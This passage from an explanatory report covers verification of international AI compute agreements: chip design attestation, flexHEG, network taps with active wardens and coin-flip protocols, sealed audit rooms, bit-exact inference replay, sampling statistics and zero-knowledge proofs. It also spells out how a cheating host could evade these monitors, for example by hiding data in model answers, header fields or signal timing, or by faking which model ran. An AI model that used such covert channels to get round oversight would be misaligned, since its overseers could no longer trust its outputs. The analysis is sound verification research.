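If the two sides cannot trust the manufacturer, they could try to check the chip itself. Baker and colleagues call their proposal hardware design attestation. Engineers describe a modern chip in code, and software turns that code first into a list of logic gates and then into a layout for the factory. An inspector would follow the process in reverse:

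1. The manufacturer discloses the code and the layout, at least for the chip's security functions.
2. The inspector takes a random sample of chips, strips and scans their layers, and compares the images with the layout.
3. The inspector works out the gates and connections from the layout and checks that they match the code.
4. Experts search the code for hidden functions.

The last step is necessary because a chip can match its design perfectly and still contain a backdoor its designer put there. The researchers in the chip-imaging studies described earlier could trust the original design, but an inspector checking a rival state's chip could not.

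The third step can also be done by rerunning the design software and checking whether it produces the same layout. But the software may produce a different layout each time, and running it for a single modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Scanning is slow too, since a chip may have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies of the chip to different depths and scanning them all at once, which needs more chips and microscopes, or scanning only the security functions, which brings back the risk of a decoy.

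AI may make it easier to search for hidden functions. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and Alam, 2026) surveys the use of language models to analyse chip designs and identify threats, with an open-source Nvidia accelerator as its example. It concludes that AI can speed up the work considerably, but engineers still have to support the AI's findings with simulations and formal reasoning. Each side could run its own AI system on the published code, so neither would have to rely on the other's.

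Manufacturers will not want to publish their most valuable designs. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly taken much of this information already, so disclosing it may do less harm than it seems. In 2025 they still listed comparing scanned layouts with design code as an unsolved research problem.

### Whether the small processor helps

A separate guarantee processor is attractive mainly because its makers can publish its design without revealing how the AI chip works. It can also be simpler than the AI chip, because speed matters less, and the same design could serve chips from several companies. Baker and colleagues see similar advantages in devices outside the chip, a group that for them includes flexHEG and network taps, because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing chips. But such devices have to infer from outside what a chip is doing, so their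 results are less precise.

The large number of chips also helps the inspector. In a warhead inspection, one rigged device in the right place is enough to pass off a decoy. A host that wanted to train a large model in secret would have to tamper with many units. Suppose it has rigged 1,000 out of 100,000, and the inspector examines 300 at random. If an examination always reveals tampering, the chance that the inspector finds nothing is:

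0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

Ansari argues that cost would make it impractical, even for a state, to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor added during design or manufacture is the more serious threat because it would be in every chip. Random selection cannot help if the inspector's equipment fails to detect the backdoor. Petrie and Aarne accept that a state subject to inspection might help design or build flexHEG, and could use that role to add weaknesses that would be very hard to find.

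An inspector can tolerate a few bad devices among thousands, but the host needs every one to be safe, because a single compromised unit might be enough to steal a model. The host could reduce this risk by controlling the building's outside connections and searching anyone who leaves.

The guarantee processor may not be very small, either. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, though they say that less might do. Even if a Blackwell had no more transistors than the older H100, an equal share would be:

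80,000,000,000 / 192 ≈ 417 million

That is only a rough guide to the size of a differently designed processor, but it is nearly 100,000 times the size of the 6502. Both sides could read the published design of such a chip, but they could not examine every transistor in a finished one, as they might with a 6502.

A circuit that does less can be much simpler. Ansari describes a design by Petrie for security blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, about nine times as many as the 6502. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Each block would check a signed licence, count down an allowance of computing and stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against side channels and electrical attacks. The blocks could limit how much a chip computes but would not show which model it had trained.

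### How close the technology is

Ansari's review sorts 20 hardware-related mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, then rates how ready each one is. Some have different ratings for different versions. These are representative examples:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud companies' usage records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
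| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, registers of AI chips, software that estimates a chip's location |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FlexHEG, operation counters on the chip, confidential computing for treaty checks, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Cryptographic approval of each training run by several governments |

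Most of the mechanisms that are ready now suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. A treaty between rivals would depend more on the ones that still need research. Physical inspection is the main exception, but inspectors walking through a data centre can count the chips but can't tell what they are computing. Ansari based the ratings on published literature rather than a panel of experts, so they may miss progress that companies or governments have kept secret.

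Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an AI chip's power use in detail from outside the chip. Power readings are hard to fake without altering the equipment, and they can help show what type of work a chip is doing. But they don't give the guarantee processor access to the chip's data, and the more ambitious checks need that access. In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured the full flexHEG architecture or tested it against physical attacks. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, less than half the lowest cost estimate for a major project.

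## Monitoring AI data centres with devices that only one side trusts

FlexHEG would put a small monitoring processor beside every AI chip, and the host and the inspector would both have to trust it. In 2026 Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed giving up the search for a processor that both sides trust. He and several co-authors have designed monitoring equipment in which each side trusts only its own electronics and uses them to check the other's.

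An earlier version of the plan needed network taps that both sides trusted. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* calls those taps a critical point of failure for both parties and proposes passive taps as an improvement. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to chips that two rival states could both trust. He cites the failed attempts in nuclear arms control and the difficulty of detecting altered dopants.

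### What both sides can inspect

Under Cankaya's rule, a side should never trust a chip that it did not make and assemble at home, however carefully it inspects the chip. It should not trust foreign software either, unless someone can prove mathematically that the software does what it should. The two sides would jointly inspect only parts that contain no logic.

The most important of these is the optical splitter. The simplest type is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one crosses into the other and both carry the same signal. A splitter should contain nothing but glass, so an inspector with a microscope has a fair chance of noticing anything else. If that isn't enough, the inspector could replace the splitter and take the original to a laboratory.

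The other basic part is the one-way link, which the inspector needs in order to send requests into the host's building without opening a path for secrets to come out. An ordinary optical connection has a laser and a light sensor at each end. A one-way link has only a laser at the sending end and only a sensor at the receiving end, with a component between them that blocks light travelling backwards. The host can also attach splitters to the link to check for light going the wrong way.

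A supporter of the plan has nicknamed it the "Glass Perimeter", because glass is all that connects one side's electronics to the other's.

The equipment would only record a fingerprint of everything that entered or left the data centre. To check compliance, the inspector could later choose fingerprints at random and ask the host to account for them. The host would then put the original data into a guarded room, where computers belonging to each side would re-run the work and compare their answers. The reasoning is that AI chips are of little use to a host that cannot send them instructions and get results back, and that results from a secret project could not leave the data centre if all the traffic matched declared work.

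### One packet through the gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a Secure Gateway Device, which would handle all traffic between a data centre's internal network and the outside world.

That traffic travels in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the content, and a header, which holds the addresses and other details that get it to its destination. A packet carrying part of a chatbot's answer to a customer would go through these steps:

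1. An AI server sends the packet to the gateway. The packet is usually still unencrypted, because the data centre encrypts traffic for the outside world at a later stage.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites every header field that the sender could fill as it liked. It sets unused padding to zero and puts agreed random numbers in the other fields.
3. The warden holds the packet for a moment and releases it on a fixed schedule.
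4. The inspector's hash processor calculates a hash commitment from the payloads of a group of packets. The packets themselves go on to the customer.
5. The hash passes through a re-timer that belongs to the host, which sends it out again as a new signal.
6. An optical splitter divides this signal, so the inspector and the host each get a copy. Each side notes when the hash arrived.
7. The host calculates the hash from its own record of the traffic and checks that the two match.

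The second step is there because a computer can use any free choice as a code. If either of two numbers would work in a header field, the computer can signal "yes" or "no" to an accomplice by choosing between them, but overwriting the field destroys the message.

The warden also has to keep the network working. Suppose a customer's computer labels its connection 5000 and the warden changes the label to 41873. When the reply comes back addressed to 41873, the warden must restore the original label, or the customer's computer will ignore it. The warden therefore keeps a table of every open connection. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each entry takes about 200 bytes.

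The parts divide between the two sides as follows:

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Either side can examine them |
| Hash processor | Inspector | The host recalculates each hash |
| Re-timer | Host | The hash processor receives a copy of the re-timer's output and compares it with what it sent |
| Active warden | Neither | Both sides compare its output with the agreed random numbers |

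Sandia's split design also gave each party its own output unit, but both parties still relied on the red chip in the middle. The gateway has no processor that both parties must rely on. Even if the inspector's hash processor were malicious and could read all the host's traffic, the host would see everything the processor sent out.

If the hash and the host's copy arrive at the same time, the host's check can detect a false hash only after the inspector has it. A typical hash is 256 bits long, enough to hold an encryption key. The host could prevent this by having its re-timer hold each hash until the check is complete. The inspector would soon notice if hashes stopped coming.

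The inspector no longer has to trust a processor that the host made, but its own hash processor sits in the host's building. If the host secretly replaced or altered it, the inspector would receive fingerprints of whatever traffic the host chose. The inspector therefore still has to know that the processor in use is its own and has not been altered.

### Choosing random numbers together

Some header fields contain random numbers to protect the connection from outsiders, who could hijack it if they could predict the values. The warden would weaken that protection by filling those fields according to a fixed rule. But if either side chose the random numbers by itself, it could hide messages in them.

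Cankaya and colleagues therefore use a coin-flip protocol. Suppose the warden needs a four-bit number:

1. The host's generator picks 1011 and the inspector's picks 0110. Each keeps its number secret.
2. Each side sends the other a hash commitment to its number.
3. Once both commitments have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
4. They compare the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match.

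1011 XOR 0110 = 1101

To get 0000, the host would have had to pick the same number as the inspector. It had to commit before seeing that number, so its chance of success was 1 in 16. The result is random as long as at least one side picks at random. A side that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the refusal would be obvious.

To stop the other side from guessing such a short number, each commitment would also need random filler, like the template on Princeton's punched cards.

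The two sides would generate long lists of these numbers in advance, so no packet has to wait for a coin flip. The warden would use them in order, so no one could save a convenient number for later. Both sides would watch the warden's output through splitters to confirm that it had used the right numbers.

### Removing what the bits do not show

Two light signals can carry the same bits and still differ. A sender might hide a second message by varying the light in a way that an ordinary receiver ignores, or by sending some pulses slightly early or late. The host would get the correct hash and see nothing wrong, but the inspector's specially built receiver would pick up the second message.

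The host's re-timer removes such messages by converting the incoming light into electrical bits with a sensor, then sending those bits out again with its own laser. This discards any peculiarities in the original light. The re-timer also releases the bits in batches or on its own schedule, which erases patterns in their timing.

A rigged device can still pass one bit of information to the other side by deliberately sending a wrong result at a chosen moment. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

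### A tap that cannot be reprogrammed

The hash processor sits in the middle of the host's network and constantly receives confidential data, so Cankaya wants it only to separate headers from payloads, calculate hashes and send them out. It should never try to work out whether a payload is an answer, a picture or a model's weights. Its circuits should be fixed, with no means of loading a new program.

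A device like this is hard to attack through the traffic it handles. Software that interprets files can have flaws that a carefully written file may exploit. A circuit that treats every payload as meaningless bits offers few such openings. Unlike flexHEG, the device also needs no updates. If the rules of an agreement change, only the programs in the guarded room have to change.

The drawback is that the inspector doesn't know what each hash represents. One hash might cover the end of one answer and the start of another. The host would therefore keep an index recording, for example, that the hashes from a certain minute cover the answer to a certain request. The inspector doesn't have to trust the index, because the computers in the guarded room can check it against the data.

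The warden is harder to keep simple. It has to follow each connection from start to finish, and for some kinds of traffic it must adjust numbers in every packet in both directions. Cankaya and colleagues expect a large data centre to spread this work over many software-based units. That would be practical, but it fits poorly with the plan for a tap with no software. An FPGA could do this work with fixed circuits, though these would be more complicated than a hash circuit.

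### Storage and cost

The host has to keep the original data for as long as the inspector may ask about it. Cankaya and colleagues work out a deliberately pessimistic case with 100,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Each token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of wrapping:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 40 billion bytes a second

Over a year this comes to about 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 a drive, the host would pay about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. This covers only the drives, not spare copies or the machines to run them, but compressing the data and packing several tokens together would greatly reduce the total.

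The inspector would need about 200 petabytes to store a 32-byte hash for every packet. If each hash covered 100 packets, 2 petabytes would be enough. Larger groups save space, but each time the inspector picks a hash, the host has to produce more data and the computers in the guarded room have to re-run more work.

Grouping also protects the host. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered only one, and the wrapping were predictable, the inspector could calculate all 200,000 hashes in advance and read the traffic by looking them up. Longer stretches of text are much harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a specialised chip that can try 5.2 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month. Suppose that at each point in a sentence only about 1,000 tokens are likely to come next. The number of likely seven-token sequences is then:

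1,000⁷ = 10²¹

This is about twice what the chip could try. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per hash, and a group of 100 packets would easily exceed that.

The equipment itself looks cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates that a data centre with 200,000 AI chips exchanges about 600 gigabits a second with the outside world when it answers customers. He then allows for 100 times as much traffic. That would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers, the parts that convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each:

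150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

The company xAI spent about $9.3 billion on a data centre of roughly this kind, so the taps would add around 0.01 percent to the cost. The estimate covers only materials, so guards, inspectors, the room for re-running work and the engineering would cost extra.

### What has to be true of the building

The gateway is useful only if communication can't bypass it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. A host could in principle communicate with its own chips by radio, through the power cables or through changes in heat.

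Cankaya therefore assumes a closely guarded building. The two sides would continuously monitor who goes in and out, which equipment those people touch, how the taps are wired, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds. The inspector would install the sensors, which could send out nothing except an alarm. Inspectors would also occasionally examine randomly chosen splitters and links, and check who had made each device. Cankaya considers physical monitoring unavoidable for the foreseeable future, because no seal or enclosure gives full assurance against an opponent whose abilities are unknown.

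The plan therefore depends on inspectors more than its electronics might suggest. The UK-Norway exercises showed how hard it can be to seal and watch even a small site for a few days. A large AI data centre would need watching for years while technicians constantly replaced broken parts.

Cankaya does not expect the system to stop every hidden message. He assumes that a host which has signed an agreement wants to keep any cheating secret. The inspector then only has to make cheating a bad bet:

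chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

If the host would lose ten times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10 percent should deter it.

The calculation assumes that a detected mismatch proves that the host cheated. But a hash might also fail to match because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the host's stored data. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but accepting every excuse would remove the deterrent against cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal error rate and agree on a procedure for investigating errors, though he has not yet worked out that procedure.

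### The case for speed

Supporters like taps mainly because they might be ready soon. Building flexHEG fully into AI chips would probably take years, whereas Cankaya wants a system that can be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts that companies already sell. Nobody has yet shown that this is achievable.

The separate parts of this arrangement have been built before. The German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic, and researchers have built active wardens for links of 100 gigabits a second. But those wardens had a single owner who trusted them. Cankaya and colleagues propose using wardens between two parties who distrust each other, and they acknowledge that the full arrangement still needs testing. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit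 link.

### Objections and replies

Cankaya raises one of the strongest objections himself. Splitters are simple, but a computer cannot use their light until a transceiver turns it into bits. At modern speeds, that conversion requires a sophisticated signal processor. Securing the supply of such chips takes years and expensive facilities, even when only one government has to trust them.

His answer is to let each side use its own transceivers while the other watches through splitters. This protects the host, because a rigged transceiver in the inspector's equipment cannot get a hidden signal past the host's re-timer. It helps the inspector less, because the inspector depends on those transceivers to record the traffic correctly. Under the rule about home-made chips, a country that makes none would have no electronics it could rely on. The plan therefore suits an agreement between the United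 States and China better than one that gives every member the right to inspect.

Encryption is another problem, because a hash of encrypted data shows little unless someone can decrypt the data later. Cankaya says data centres usually decrypt traffic before it reaches his proposed tap. Where they don't, the host normally holds the keys and can hand them over in the guarded room once they are no longer in use. The two sides could generate those keys by coin flip to stop the host hiding messages in its choice of key.

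Confidential computing is the exception, because it hides the keys even from the owner of the machines. Nvidia is extending it to more of the connections between its chips. Cankaya would have the host leave the tapped connections unencrypted, so customers would lose some protection against a dishonest data centre owner. He argues that the taps would make up for this by recording any data the owner tried to take out.

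Some traffic never reaches the boundary. AI chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single group. A tap between such groups could miss a training run carried out entirely inside one. Cankaya's main reply is that the finished model still has to leave the building to be useful elsewhere. But the host might keep the model where it is, ask it a secret question and send out a short answer.

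Taps inside the data centre would help, but they are much harder to build. Recording everything is impractical, so Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every optical link between groups of chips. An optical switch would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder, and the host could not tell which link the inspector was recording. This would cost about $25,000 for a group of 256 chips, or 0.2 percent of the group's price.

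Splitters also weaken the signal. One that diverts 10 percent of the light causes a loss of:

−10 × log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 decibels

Cankaya expects even this small loss to cause noticeably more failures across a large data centre, because many links have little light to spare. Splitters also cannot copy signals from copper cables, which connect many of the chips that sit close together. Tapping these cables would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and at least a year of work before manufacturing could begin.

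The most serious weakness that Cankaya and colleagues found lies in the ordinary answers that the data centre sends to customers. The warden can clean a header, but it can't rewrite an answer without risking its quality. A model could often have given a slightly different answer to the same question, and the host might use that freedom to hide data. Even if the inspector re-ran the work with the best methods they considered, they estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits unnoticed. For 200,000 chips, this allows:

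200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a host could send out a stolen or secretly trained model of 1 terabyte in less than three days. This assumes that every chip is answering questions at full speed and that the host controls all the answers, so a real leak would probably be slower. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Cankaya and colleagues hope to prevent leaks through the models' answers by making those answers exactly repeatable.

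Critics also point out that a host could obey every rule in its declared data centres and do its forbidden work in another one. Cankaya and colleagues' plan doesn't cover hidden data centres, which would have to be found in other ways, such as through registers of AI chips and ordinary intelligence work. This division is reasonable, but the taps can't be used to verify a limit on a country's total AI work unless the inspector knows where nearly all of the country's chips are.

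### The state of the prototypes

Amodo, a research and development company in Sheffield, England, is doing much of the practical work. Its head, tomsmilton, acknowledges in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the company has an interest in promoting the field.

In July 2026, AI company staff called on the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Shortly afterwards, Amodo wrote *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which describes a pilot under way that combines network taps with software for re-running work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company is also working on tap design, packet hashing, power measurements and ways to wipe a computer's memory.

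Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster and invited attacks on it. A government-funded team carries out the attacks, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is a better test than a demonstration run by the equipment's designers, as most demonstrations were in the early American work on warheads.

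Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports an attempt to hash traffic as fast as a 400-gigabit link carries it, which is about 50 gigabytes a second. If all the packets are as small as possible, nearly 600 million arrive every second. The engineers sent test traffic to a server with a 32-core processor and tried several ways of calculating the hashes.

Two of the methods, SipHash and AES-GMAC, kept up with the traffic when packets were 1,500 bytes or more. None kept up with the smallest packets, even though the machine generating the traffic could not fill the link. The engineers also tried a network card with its own processors. Its built-in encryption hardware reached only about 162 gigabits a second, because the data had to pass through the card's memory twice.

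The successful methods may not suit the Secure Gateway Device. SipHash and AES-GMAC both calculate a fingerprint from the data and a secret key. If only the inspector has the key, the host cannot recalculate the fingerprint to check for leaks. If the host also has the key, it can construct different data with the same AES-GMAC fingerprint, so the fingerprint no longer ties the host to the original data. BLAKE3 avoids this problem because it needs no key, but in Amodo's tests it kept up with the link only when the packets were 9,000 bytes long.

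Even the methods that worked required roughly one large server for each link. Amodo concluded that this would probably be unacceptable in a data centre with more than 10,000 monitored links, and that some plans would need FPGAs or custom chips. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve copies of a circuit for SHA-3, another method that needs no key, could handle about 410 gigabits a second while filling only 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA. Amodo listed an FPGA prototype as future work. Amodo also had to settle exactly which parts of the traffic to hash, so that the host could reproduce them later.

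## Where complex computing remains in AI verification

Even if Cankaya's taps work perfectly, they give the inspector only a long list of hashes. A matching hash shows that the host has not changed a record since the tap captured it, but not that the host has described the work honestly or that the agreement allowed it. An unaltered record of a model helping someone design a weapon would also match its hash.

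To learn more, the inspector needs a machine that can read the data behind the hashes without passing any of it on.

### The audit facility

Cankaya would put this machine in a sealed room inside the host's data centre. It might need only three server racks. An audit would go roughly like this:

1. The inspector picks hashes at random and sends them in over a one-way link.
2. The host enters the original data, the matching index entries and details of how its computers did the work.
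3. The computers in the room hash the data again and check the result against the tap's hash.
4. They run the work again and compare the result with the one the host recorded.
5. They check whether the agreement allowed the work, for example by looking for the model on a list of approved ones.
6. If they all reach the same verdict, the room releases it to both sides at once.

The host, the inspector and a third party would each have their own set of computers in the room, with different parts and software, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect all three. If the computers' results differ, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate. A host that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the audit outright. If the second run gives a different result, the host may have lied or there may have been a technical fault.

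The room is riskier for the host than the taps are, because the inspector's programmable computers work directly on the host's models and customer data there. Cankaya thinks a leak of just a few bits could matter. After an audit, the host could have the computers fill their memory with random data and then return randomly chosen pieces of it. A computer that had kept any secrets would not have room for all the random data. For a group of AI servers, this check takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for drives.

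The delay between the work and the audit helps the inspector, who can check old records with newer software as long as the host keeps them. A host that cheats therefore has to avoid detection by software that hasn't been written yet.

### A small controller and a powerful accelerator

Rerunning AI work at a useful speed requires AI chips, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes splitting the job between a small controller, which he calls the "instructor", and an ordinary AI chip, the accelerator. The instructor holds the host's claimed result and compares it with the rerun's result. The accelerator does the heavy arithmetic, and its user does not have to trust it.

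Suppose the host claims that approved model A answered a question with the number 7,421, but a banned model produced that answer and model A would have given 3,086. The controller sends the accelerator only the question and model A, because a rigged accelerator that also received the claimed answer could return 7,421 without doing the work. If the accelerator does the arithmetic, it returns 3,086 and the controller finds the mismatch. If it guesses a four-digit number, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the claimed answer, and a real check would compare far more than four digits.

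The inputs must not reveal the answer either. Running a model once over a complete answer is quicker than generating the answer again word by word, but it gives the accelerator the text. The controller then has to withhold something else, such as the numbers the model calculates internally. A host might also hide the false result in the input data, where a rigged accelerator could find it. The controller can make this harder by checking the model against a hash that the host supplied before the work began.

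A faulty accelerator will usually cause a false alarm, because a wrong result is very unlikely to match the claim. An error in the controller could be much worse. If its comparison always returned "equal", it would pass every false record. A cheating host would make its own controller pass them too, so only the third party's controller could flag them.

This is a good reason to keep the controller small. It has to compare bits, manage memory and check signatures, and Cankaya thinks an FPGA could do this with logic simple enough to prove correct mathematically. He cites TrustGuard, an earlier design that uses a small device to recheck a processor's arithmetic before any output leaves. Its FPGA prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, which one person could read. The finished chip could still differ from the code, but each controller has to satisfy only the party that relies on it.

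### Why the same work can give different results

The comparison is useful only if honest work gives the same result twice. AI chips round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

In the first line, each 0.004 is too small to change the total. In the second, they add up to 0.008, and 1.008 rounds up to 1.01.

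An AI chip adds long lists of numbers by splitting them into groups. The grouping depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. Different groupings can round differently, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times of day. If the inspector has to tolerate such differences, a host can blame rounding for a mismatch or hide messages in them.

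Much of this variation turns out to be predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on several kinds of Nvidia chip. When he kept the conditions the same, the results matched to the last bit, even on different copies of the same chip. Adding requests to a batch often changed the results, but the content of those requests made no difference. The only true randomness came from a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. A host would have to avoid those and log:

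- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format the chip used;
- how the host divided the work among its chips;
- the versions of all the software;
- the batch size at every step.

Only the batch size changes while the system runs, and logging it adds one number per step. Chatbots also choose between likely words partly at random, so the host would need to keep the random numbers used.

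With this information, the inspector may not need the host's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips. He tested it mostly on single blocks of a model with 4 billion weights, but also on a full pass through all 36 blocks. An inspector could run such a program on a processor made in their own country, though Cankaya did not design his program for speed.

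Knowing the batch size is not always enough to reproduce a result. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests on software that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. One common way of compressing the calculation to 8-bit numbers changed the results by up to 0.03, depending on the other inputs in the batch. A host using that method would have to store every batch in full, and each audit would bring other customers' requests into the room.

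The host could instead use software that always adds in the same order. Cankaya cites one version that reduced the chips' speed by about 20 percent, although the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own. Hardware can help too. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) describes a small commercial AI chip that gave identical results at every batch size tested, but large data centres mainly use other kinds of chip.

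### How many records to check

Running everything again would take roughly as much computing as the original work, so the inspector checks a sample. If a fraction p of the records is bad and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the records are bad, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, the same odds as in the flexHEG example. So if 300 checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can rule out a violation rate above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. More checks bring the limit down:

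| Checks, all clean | Violation rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% |

The number of checks an inspector needs doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. A billion records require no more checks than a million, which makes sampling attractive for AI verification.

The formula assumes that each check finds any fault present. If a check catches only half of the bad records, 300 clean checks rule out a fault rate above 2 percent, not 1 percent. If it catches one in ten, they rule out only a rate above 10 percent. A trick that the check never catches could be in every record. One such danger, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem, is that a host could design code and data to fool a partial re-run.

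In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 AI chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so even 1 percent would be 170 million requests. Sampling should catch a host that diverts a large share of its chips to a secret project, but it is much worse at catching rare misuse. If 1,000 of those 17 billion requests helped someone build a weapon, 300 random checks would have about a 1 in 57,000 chance of including any of them.

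Even rare technical faults can also cause false alarms. If they spoiled one record in 10,000, an inspector making 300 checks a day would find about 11 mismatches a year at a host that had done nothing wrong.

### A neutral data centre

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose instead to move the audit out of the host's building and into a separate data centre, preferably in a neutral country, which the two sides would build, guard and monitor together. The host would send its data there encrypted, and the inspector's tests would run on it under confidential computing.

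A site in a neutral country should suit the inspector, because the host would not control the building. One site could also serve many data centres, leaving fewer audit rooms to guard. The host would take on more risk than under Cankaya's plan, because its secrets would leave its territory. The neutral country could also seize the site. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device there.

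The choice of chips is a bigger difference. Cankaya wants each side to rely on its own controller, but confidential computing again requires trust in the chip's maker. Harack and colleagues think the two sides could start building such a site immediately, but admit it would face security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Baker and colleagues also list small, jointly secured clusters of computers among the things still to build.

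### Proofs instead of a facility

Zero-knowledge proofs might make the room unnecessary. The host's computers produce a proof that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output. The inspector checks the proof at home on its own computer and never receives the model. The Princeton group's preloaded neutron detectors were a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof.

The host first rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations between whole numbers. Most of the work is then sums with very many terms. To check a sum, the inspector's computer sends the host a series of random challenges, and each round halves the number of terms still in question. A sum of 2²⁰ (about a million) terms takes 20 rounds, and a host that gave a false total would almost certainly fail the check.

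Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured several systems and found that producing a proof took about 90 to 11,000 times as long as the computation itself. The highest ratios were for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a way to audit training that takes less computation, in which the host proves how well the finished model does on text that the auditor picks. This gives little information about how much computing went into the model, so it would not verify a limit on training.

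For models with 13 billion weights, proofs on a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, take roughly this long:

| What the host proves | Time |
|---|---|
| One pass through 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens | 327 seconds |
| The finished model's performance on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

Harack and colleagues judged such proofs impractical at scale, but sampling makes them look more affordable. At 803 seconds each, 300 proofs would take:

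300 × 803 / 86,400 ≈ 2.8 days

Three chips could therefore do it in a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce enough proofs each day to rule out a violation rate above 0.028 percent. He expects each proof to take only ten times as long for a model 100 times larger. That estimate rests on results for models of up to 13 billion weights, and leading models are much larger. Xia and colleagues also got slower results when they ran the public version of the same software. At their speed, each proof for a model with 7 billion weights would take about 25 minutes.

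The company Attestable reports much faster proofs, at 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of 12 August 2026, the company had not said which proof system it used. An inspector needs to know the proof system to judge what a valid proof rules out.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another shortcut, which takes milliseconds where an older system needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. It gives up some secrecy by revealing a random sample of the model's internal values and weights. A host might accept that inside a sealed room, but then the proof would not remove the need for the room.

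Matching the arithmetic of AI chips may be harder than reducing the computation the proofs require. The proofs use whole numbers, while the chips use rounded decimals, so the computation in the proof is not exactly the one that ran. Cankaya's program could in principle run inside a proof and reproduce the rounding, but nobody has shown how to do this efficiently.

A valid proof doesn't show that a large model ran, either. Xia and colleagues note that a company can choose the weights of a large model so that it does no more than a much smaller one. In an inspection, a host could declare the large model, run the small one and use the spare chips for something else.

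An inspector also has to read the code, because the software can contain mistakes even if the mathematics is sound. In the version that Xia and colleagues tested, someone could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the program did not tie the weights to the claim.

### Deciding what was permitted

An outside expert could inspect some of this almost as fully as they could a warhead-verification device. The controller only has to check whether two lists of numbers are equal, which is simpler than the twelve-bin comparison in Princeton's IBX II. Confirming that a model is on an approved list is just as easy, because the controller can compare hashes.

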